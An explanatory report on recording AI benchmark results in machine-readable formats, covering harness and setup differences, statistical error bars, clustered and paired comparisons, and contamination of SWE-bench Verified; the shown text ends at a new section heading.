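# Machine-readable formats for reporting AI evaluation results and their uncertainty

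## What an evaluation result contains and what a single score leaves out

An AI evaluation result measures how well a model did on a test. For language models, most results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish results in papers and on product pages, other groups gather them into leaderboards, and companies and regulators rely on them to choose a model or judge its risks. Most readers see only the headline score, a single aggregate number for one model on one benchmark. Machine-readable formats store that score with the information needed to interpret it, in files that a program can read and compare.

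A case from 2023 shows what happens without those facts. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced a family of language models from Meta, reported that the largest model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, then noticed a much lower MMLU score for the same model. Hugging Face staff reran several models on the same questions with three harnesses and described the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* A harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with Stanford's HELM, 63.6 with the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and 48.8 with the harness the leaderboard used, which came from the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI.

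The three programs showed the model slightly different text. The Berkeley code and HELM began the prompt with a line naming the subject, which the EleutherAI harness left out. HELM and EleutherAI put "Question:" before the question, and only EleutherAI put "Choices:" before the options. All three placed five solved examples before each item.

The scoring rules differed more. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The Berkeley code compared only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and gave the point if the correct letter had the highest. HELM scored the token the model would produce, so the answer was wrong if an irrelevant word was more probable than the correct letter. The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together, so the wording of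 each option also affected the score.

| Model | HELM | Berkeley code | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

HELM and the Berkeley code gave scores within two and a half points of each other on every model Hugging Face tried. This suggests that the complete-answer rule was the main cause of the gap, although the staff did not vary the prompt and scoring rule separately. A fixed correction would not repair the numbers, because the EleutherAI harness scored LLaMA 65B about 15 points lower and the much weaker GPT-NeoX-20B about 7 points higher. It also changed a ranking, with Falcon-40B beating LLaMA 65B there and nowhere else.

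Contributors to the EleutherAI harness soon rewrote its MMLU code to match the Berkeley version, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. From then on, identifying the procedure required the harness's version number as well as its name. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared results format, treats 63.7 and 48.8 as two valid results that differ in one recorded fact, the harness.

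### From one item to a headline score

People have to make choices at nearly every step of producing a benchmark score. For example, one MMLU item is about how glucose enters a muscle cell. It has four options, and the correct one is A, protein transporters called GLUT4. The evaluation harness puts the item in a prompt and sends it to the model. It then extracts an answer from the response, compares it with the key and stores an item score, here 1 or 0. After the last item, it averages the item scores to get the headline score.

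The first is the model itself. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that sources may list a single model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". A family name alone can leave it unclear which dated version answered. For models with downloadable weights, the company that hosts the model matters too. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI describes running several open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. In one case the setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, never reached the host, so all three levels performed the same. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids, and that widened the differences between hosts.

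An evaluation result also includes the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. In four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. When it tested one model across prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance alone could account for that spread because the benchmark has only 198 items, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that developers' published scores on this benchmark match independent runs, so a 15-point gap like LLaMA's on a multiple-choice test seems more typical of 2023 than of today. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness, because the way a host batches requests can still change an answer, according to *Automated Evaluation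 of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union.

Scoring can be as simple as matching the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against tests, and benchmarks with free-text answers often use a second language model as judge, which the result then also needs to identify. The number of attempts can affect the score more than the scoring method does. Under pass@k, an item counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same model, LLaMA 65B, scored 23.7 with one attempt and 79.3 with a hundred, though Meta's team also raised the temperature for the second figure.

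Finally, a single score doesn't show which items were averaged. When OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. The benchmark's name may not identify the items precisely either. Reuel and colleagues trace a reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" to one subject area within MATH-500, as published by one aggregator.

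An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. Computing resources can affect the score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents write and run programs. Anthropic's engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, in six steps from strict enforcement of each task's specified resources to no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between the two extremes.

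Providing up to about three times the specified resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model could succeed by methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software libraries, and this changed what the test measured. Anthropic tested this rigorously only on its own models. It advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps under 3 points on such benchmarks until the setups are documented and matched.

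### Log, record and document

Evaluators can keep this information at three levels of detail. The run log is the file that a harness writes about one evaluation run. It usually includes item-level data, which are the model's answer and score on each item. The result record is a short structured file with the score and the conditions under which the evaluator obtained it. The third level is a document for human readers, which can be a paper, a leaderboard page, a model card (a description of a model, its uses and its test results) or a system card (the long report that a developer publishes with a frontier model).

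The leaderboard gave readers only a score for LLaMA 65B. A result record with the harness's name and version would have been enough to warn them that the scores were not comparable. A run log would have contained the exact prompts and the probabilities behind each item score, which would have been enough to work out why the harnesses disagreed. Similarly, for Anthropic's crashes, a log distinguishes a task that ran out of memory from one that the model got wrong, while the headline score counts both as zeros.

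Anyone with the item-level data can recompute the average or compute a different one, but nobody can recover the item-level data from the average. NAAIMES therefore calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and asks evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, the host, the exact version of the code and all settings. These logs contain the test questions, however, and NAAIMES also recommends keeping questions or answers private so that later models cannot train on them. A result record contains no test questions, so an evaluator can publish it even when the log has to stay private.

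### What makes a file machine-readable

US federal law, as printed in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), defines machine-readable data as data that a computer can easily process "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". A PDF rarely meets the requirement that no meaning be lost. Software can extract "63.4" from a table, but the benchmark, the number of examples in the prompt and whether a higher score is better are given in a caption or elsewhere in the text.

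A structured file attaches a name to each value. The usual format is JSON, plain text made up of names and values. A fragment of a result record for an imaginary benchmark could look like this:

```json
{"benchmark": "Example-500", "metric": "accuracy", "unit": "proportion",
 "score": 0.80, "lower_is_better": false, "n_items": 500,
 "harness": {"name": "example-harness", "version": "2.1"}}
```

Each named value is a field, and each field has a type: text for the benchmark, a number for the score, true or false for the direction of the scale. Direction needs its own field because, as Batzner and colleagues note, 0.31 is a good result on a toxicity measure, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test. Units also matter. Meta reported LLaMA's MMLU score as 63.4 and Hugging Face reported its own result as 0.637. A person can easily see that these are close, but a program that compares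 the raw numbers would find a hundredfold difference.

A schema is a formal list of fields, with their types and rules, that a computer can check a file against in a process called validation. JSON Schema (2022), the project behind a widely used language for writing schemas, gives the example of a rule that allows only objects, true-or-false values and the empty value "null", so the value true passes and the number 123 fails. A schema for evaluation results could similarly reject a score of 80 where the unit is a proportion between 0 and 1.

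The designers of a reporting format must decide which fields are required and which are optional. If temperature is required, thousands of older results can never be included because nobody recorded it. If it is optional, many contributors will leave it blank, and a program that silently fills in a default records a value that nobody reported. Validation checks an entry's form, not its truth. A validator can confirm that an "n_items" value of 500 is a whole number, but not that the harness ran 500 items.

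### What 80% on 500 items leaves open

Suppose that the model in the fragment has answered 400 of the 500 items correctly, and that its developer publishes only "80%".

Part of that figure is due to chance, since another 500 questions of the same kind, or a second run on these, would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times. The true value depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two require different calculations.

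Contamination is a separate problem that adding more test items does not fix. It occurs when a model has been exposed to test items or their answers, either in training or during the test, for instance by looking them up online. A contaminated model may score higher than it would on questions that are new to it.

From the 80% alone, a reader cannot tell:

- which version of the model answered, on whose servers, and with what prompt, temperature and reasoning effort;
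- which harness and scoring rule turned the answers into points;
- whether all 500 items ran. If 25 crashed and the evaluator dropped them, 80% could mean 380 correct answers out of 475; with the crashes counted as failures, the same run would score 76%;
- how many attempts the model had at each item, and whether one success among them was enough;
- whether the evaluator refined the prompt on the same items that produced the final score, which NAAIMES lists among the most common and consequential mistakes;
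- how wide the confidence interval is, and which of NIST's two kinds of accuracy it describes;
- whether the model had already met some of the items;
- whether the result is first-party, from the model's developer, or third-party, from someone independent;
- which 100 items the model got wrong. Two models can both score 80% and fail on entirely different questions, and a paired comparison, which sets them against each other item by item, is impossible without the item-level data.

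## Error bars: NIST's re-analysis of three benchmarks

In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST ran 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a science test; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU. It calculated error bars in several ways for what it calls benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions).

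NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave nearly the same scores but intervals of different widths. The formula most evaluators use gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, even when both are estimated from the same answers. Readers can't tell which comparison an interval supports unless it is labeled with the quantity it estimates.

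### The standard error of a score

The derivations below follow *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applies decades-old statistics to language-model evaluation. They assume that the benchmark's creators drew its n items at random from a very large population of possible items. Nobody builds a benchmark quite this way, but without some such assumption, a score supports no conclusion about items outside the benchmark.

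Call the score on one item s. When items are independent, the variance of their total is the sum of their variances, n × Var(s). Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves Var(s)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √( Var(s) / n )

If every item scores 0 or 1 and the model gets a share p of them right, Var(s) equals p(1 − p), so

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

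With many items, the average follows a roughly normal distribution by the central limit theorem, so 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The model that answered 400 of 500 items correctly has a standard error of √(0.16/500), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the interval would take four times as many items, or 2,000.

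### Why one formula fits only one kind of accuracy

The choice of items and the randomness of each run both contribute to this error. Let x be the model's average score on an item over endless repeats, and σ² the variance of its repeated answers to that item. The total variance then splits into a part between items and a part within them:

Var(s) = Var(x) + average σ²

An evaluator can ask for K answers to each item and average them, which divides the within-item part by K and leaves the between-item part alone. For generalized accuracy both parts count:

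SE (generalized) = √( (Var(x) + average σ² / K) / n )

For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed. Some are harder than others, but that is a known feature of the test and no longer a matter of luck. Only the answers can vary:

SE (benchmark) = √( average σ² / (K × n) )

When a model answers each item once, the usual standard error formula estimates the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who uses it for benchmark accuracy gets an interval that is too wide, because the formula includes variation from sampling items and the benchmark's items are fixed.

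How much too wide the interval is depends on how consistently the model answers each item. If it always gets the same 400 items right and the same 100 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with a standard error of zero, while the standard error of its generalized accuracy is 1.8 points. If it instead has an 80% chance of getting each item right, all the variance is within items, and both standard errors are 1.8 points. A single run can produce 400 correct answers in either case, so calculating an interval for benchmark accuracy requires either further assumptions or at least two answers to each item.

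Real models fall between these extremes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. Wang found that the success rates of individual items roughly follow a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, with most items either easy or nearly hopeless for a given model. Under that distribution exactly half of the variance lies between items and half within them. For the 80% model this would give:

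| Answers per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Very many | close to 0 | 1.3 points |

The last column shows that beyond a handful of answers per item, only new items make the generalized score more precise. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

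An evaluator who collects four answers to each of 500 items has to average within each item before calculating the error, because the 2,000 answers are not independent observations. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeating each item. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero removes the variation within items but triples the variation between them, which repetition cannot reduce.

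### What a mixed model adds

NIST's main proposal is to estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, or GLMMs, which other sciences have long used and AI evaluators seldom do. A simple GLMM for a benchmark would be

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − d

where p is the probability that a model answers an item correctly, a is the ability of the model and d is the difficulty of the item. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed unknown and the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one.

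On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM scores were close to the plain averages. For generalized accuracy, the GLMM had the narrowest intervals, averages over repeated answers had wider ones, and the simple average of one answer per item had the widest.

The GLMM's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. Item difficulties must roughly follow the assumed distribution, and in the simple version above, each item must be equally hard for every model after accounting for ability. An item that appeared in one model's training data would violate the second assumption. NIST found that GLMMs perform well when evaluators specify them well, and notes that they offer some ways to check their assumptions. Still, a developer could report a narrower interval than a rival's only because it used a GLMM and the rival used a simple average, and readers couldn't tell unless both named their method.

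GLMMs also describe the benchmark itself. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to which questions were hard for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. Despite the similar averages, the models were more consistent on each item in the table task, and its items varied more in difficulty. An evaluator with money for more runs would therefore gain more from repeating existing items on the logic task and from writing new items on the table task.

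### Items that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume that items are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it, so those questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

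When scores are correlated, the variance of their total includes the covariance of every pair of items. Pairs from different clusters contribute nothing on average, because the clusters are independent, but pairs from the same cluster do. Miller's clustered standard error adds them back:

SE (clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all items i and j that are different but belong to the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If every cluster has m items and any two of them have correlation ρ, each item has m − 1 partners and the formula becomes approximately

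SE (clustered) = SE × √( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Survey statisticians call the expression under the root the design effect. Suppose the 500 items consist of 100 passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points, and the interval widens to 73.9–86.1. The 500 items give the same precision as about 167 independent ones.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

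| Benchmark | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

RACE-H is another reading test, with 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages. Its clusters are small, and the correction makes little difference. For MGSM, a ratio of 1.88 with ten translations per problem implies a correlation of about 0.28. Meta's Llama 3 report was unusual in including confidence intervals, but they did not account for clusters, and Miller thinks the intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow.

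The 0.5 in the running example is an assumption, and measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 in GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. In SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from 12 software repositories, the typical correlation was about 0.04.

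Qiu also tested small samples from such a benchmark. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval for these 10-template samples was about as wide as for the 100-template samples, and it contained the target score just 51% of the time.

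Clustered methods fix this only when there are enough clusters. With 10 templates, a method that resamples whole clusters raised coverage to 85%. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, coverage was 53%, because two repositories provide very little information about how much repositories differ. Qiu addresses this by estimating ρ from other systems' results on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as ten, although the correlation varied between systems and the estimate suits a typical system best. The method needs results for each task, which the SWE-bench maintainers publish, and can't be used with headline scores alone.

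### Comparing two models

Suppose now that a rival scores 83% on the same 500 items, and leave clusters aside. The rival's standard error is 1.7 points. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add:

SE (unpaired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

This gives 2.5 points. The interval for the 3-point gap is −1.8 to 7.8, which includes zero, so the rival's lead could be luck.

However, the two models answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two scores on each item and calculates the standard error of the average difference. The result is the same as

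SE (paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the models' item scores. If r is 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the interval is 0.4 to 5.6, so the lead is statistically significant.

| Correlation | Both right | Only the first model right | Only the rival right | Both wrong | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 68 | 83 | 17 | −1.8 to 7.8 |
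| About 0.7 | 385 | 15 | 30 | 70 | 0.4 to 5.6 |

In both rows, the first model gets 400 items right and the rival gets 415. That margin of 15 could easily be due to chance if the models disagree on 151 items, but it is hard to attribute to chance if they disagree on only 45. The headline scores and their separate error bars are the same in either case, so a reader needs item-level data to tell which row describes the actual results.

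A correlation of 0.7 is somewhat optimistic. Wang found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, which implies a correlation near 0.5 when each model answers each item once. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 would widen the interval from 0.4 to 5.6 to −0.4 to 6.4, which just includes zero. Accounting for clusters would also widen the original interval enough to include zero if the differences between the models were as strongly correlated within passages as the scores were earlier.

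Repeating each item helps more when comparing models than when estimating a single score. Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same items, so pairing their results by item removes much of the variation between items. What remains is mostly randomness in the answers, which averaging repeated answers can reduce. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With one answer per item, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clusters.

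Evaluators can do a similar calculation before running a test. Miller estimates that a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, has an 80% chance of detecting a 13.2-point difference between two models if each answers every item once, or a 7.5-point difference if each answers every item ten times. This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equally good. The estimates also depend on assumed values for the spread of difficulty and the correlation between models, but many of the gaps people discuss on small benchmarks are probably too small for those benchmarks to detect reliably.

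### A leaderboard rebuilt from averages

Comparing many models on a leaderboard can also produce false positives. Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that computes confidence intervals, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons from a table of item scores. As a demonstration, Chandrahas took the MMLU scores of nine models, ranging from 69.4% to 89.9%, from a table in the Llama 3 report. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

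| Neighbouring models | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 |

MMLU has 14,042 test items, far more than most benchmarks, but a one-point gap was still in doubt because of the correction for multiple comparisons. Each of these three gaps is more than twice its unpaired standard error and would have passed a 5% test on its own. Chandrahas used Holm's method, which sorts the p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good models) and here multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35 and so on. All three pairs had a corrected p-value of 0.065, just over the 0.05 threshold.

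Nobody had published the item-level data, so Chandrahas rebuilt it. For each model, the program generated a list of 14,042 ones and zeros with the reported average. These lists reproduce the headline score and the simple standard error, but they can't be used for a paired test. Chandrahas says that at most three gaps are doubtful, because a paired test would probably be more sensitive. That seems right if the items are independent, as the rebuilt lists assume. If items within MMLU's subjects are correlated, the true standard errors are larger.

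The reconstruction also can't correct for any differences in how the scores were produced. The Llama 3 table doesn't make clear whether Meta ran every model with the same harness or copied some figures from other developers. Given the 15-point gap between harnesses for LLaMA 65B, where the scores came from matters at least as much as the choice of significance test.

### Small benchmarks

The central limit theorem applies to large samples, but newer benchmarks are often small because expert-written items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies and checked how often the usual intervals contained the true value. With 100 items, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items the rate was lower.

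The formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 19 of 20 items right has an interval of about 85% to 105%. One that gets all 20 right has an estimated variance of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 items are too few to establish that it is perfect.

For simple right-or-wrong scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacement intervals. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy under which the observed score would be unsurprising, with the standard error calculated at that accuracy rather than at the observed score. The Bayesian alternative initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the answers. With S correct answers out of n, this gives a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, whose middle 95% is the interval. Each interval takes a line or two of code to compute.

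| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 84 to 100 |
| 16 of 20 | 62 to 98 | 58 to 92 |
| 400 of 500 | 76.5 to 83.5 | 76.3 to 83.3 |

The choice of method makes almost no difference at 500 items, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual method works well on benchmarks with thousands of items. They deliberately give no cut-off. They still argue for switching because the alternatives take no extra effort and perform no worse on large samples. The choice is harder with clusters or paired models. In their simulations of small clustered benchmarks, Miller's clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the intended coverage. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the Bayesian method assumes, which gives it some advantage.

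### Variation that the interval leaves out

A correctly calculated interval can still mislead if it accounts for less uncertainty than readers assume. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, publishes intervals based only on the spread between repeated runs. Wang calls this incorrect because most readers want to know about a model's ability, not its performance on those particular tasks. In NIST's terms, the intervals are legitimate for benchmark accuracy, but they aren't labeled that way.

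Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated the Terminal-Bench intervals to include variation between tasks and between harnesses. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but the recalculated ones separated none. Messing advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on uncertainty.

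The same paper examined benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. In two applications, safety ratings and the labelling of political texts, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also included variation between prompts and judges, so correct intervals would have been about two to three times as wide. Larger samples made the problem worse because they narrowed the interval around the result from one judge and one prompt. On data from Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between two answers, the ordinary 95% interval at 2,000 comparisons covered the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

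These figures don't apply to every benchmark. On MMLU, which needs no judge, Messing found that prompt wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance. A company that will always use one judge and one prompt also doesn't need a wider interval to allow for others. For agents, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, across 22 benchmarks, that adding tasks cannot remove the uncertainty from testing models with only a few scaffolds.

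### What an uncertainty field must state

A pair of numbers labelled "95% CI" is therefore too little for a result record. For the 80% model with its clusters, an adequate entry could look like this:

```json
{"score": 0.80,
 "uncertainty": {
   "quantity": "generalized_accuracy",
   "method": "clustered standard error, normal interval",
   "standard_error": 0.031,
   "level": 0.95, "interval": [0.739, 0.861],
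   "n_items": 500,
   "n_clusters": 100, "cluster_unit": "passage",
   "answers_per_item": 1,
   "excluded": ["prompt wording", "harness", "host"]}}
```

Whether the calculation should include differences between items depends on the quantity being estimated. A program should reject a comparison between an interval for benchmark accuracy and one for generalized accuracy, but it can do that only if both records specify the quantity. The method has to be described in enough detail for someone to repeat it, because a GLMM, a Wilson interval and a clustered standard error can all give different widths for the same answers. A GLMM entry would also need to list the other models in the fit, since their answers affect the result.

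The three counts let a reader judge whether the method was suitable. Five hundred items are enough for a clustered standard error if they fall into 100 clusters, but not if they fall into two. If the items are independent, the record should give 500 clusters instead of leaving the field blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody checked. The number of answers per item shows whether the evaluator could have separated variation within items from variation between them. An interval for benchmark accuracy calculated from one answer per item deserves suspicion.

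The list of exclusions is the hardest part to fill in, because an evaluator who used one prompt and one harness cannot say how much a different prompt or harness would have changed the score. The evaluator can still name these exclusions to warn readers that the interval applies only to the setup used. An automatic check that compares a score with a threshold needs this information too.

None of these fields allows a paired comparison. The standard error of a difference depends on both models, so it doesn't belong in a record about one of them, and a developer cannot calculate it in advance for rivals that don't yet exist. A record can, however, link to the item scores. The table that Chandrahas uses for evalci needs only an item identifier, a model name and a score, with an optional column that numbers repeated answers. It lacks only a column for the cluster. Like a result record, such a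 table reveals no test questions, so an evaluator could publish it for a private benchmark too, provided that everyone who runs the benchmark uses the same identifiers.

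## Test questions seen in training: SWE-bench Verified

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which questions were chosen and how the model answered them, but not for the model having seen the questions in training. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, is an unusually well-documented case of this problem. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard benchmark in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of contamination and faulty tests.

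### How the benchmark works

Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in an open-source Python project on GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. After the model edits the code, the harness runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

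The project's own programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that is equally good. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, had this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of the tasks as more reliable. OpenAI had three experienced developers review each of 1,699 original tasks, and kept 500.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at launch, according to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers. By July 2025 the SWE-bench team had reached 65% with a scaffold of only 100 lines of Python. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the tasks.

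### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to add support for Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the issue doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

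The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500, 362 of which OpenAI did not audit. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated in an earlier review. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI first saw evidence of contamination when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require an "edit_only" parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse, because a model that remembers the project's history will pass a test that depends on an unstated detail, even though a good programmer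 would fail it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the reference patch (the original human fix) and up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model checked how much new information appeared. Each of the three models could reproduce the patch or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the experiment shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores.

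OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, mostly because of the same kinds of mismatch between tests and instructions.

### Anthropic's reply

In April 2026, two months after OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%. Anthropic agreed that its models had memorized some solutions but concluded that this did not explain the improvement.

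Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference patch and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorized the reference. Distinctive comments or copied code raised the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. A separate rule flagged comments copied word for word. If any attempt by any of the models looked memorized, Anthropic removed the task for all of them and recalculated the scores, repeating this at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

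This is good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, and Anthropic says the new model also improved on private benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score, because exposure to the same public code could have raised both models' scores without changing the difference between them. Anthropic reports that the older models did worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest, while the new model did about equally well on both. It acknowledges that this is consistent with the new model having memorized some of the harder tasks.

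OpenAI's audit gives another reason for doubt. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks per run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. Either many of those tests were easier to satisfy than OpenAI's reviewers thought, or the model used details that the task descriptions omit.

### Searching the training data

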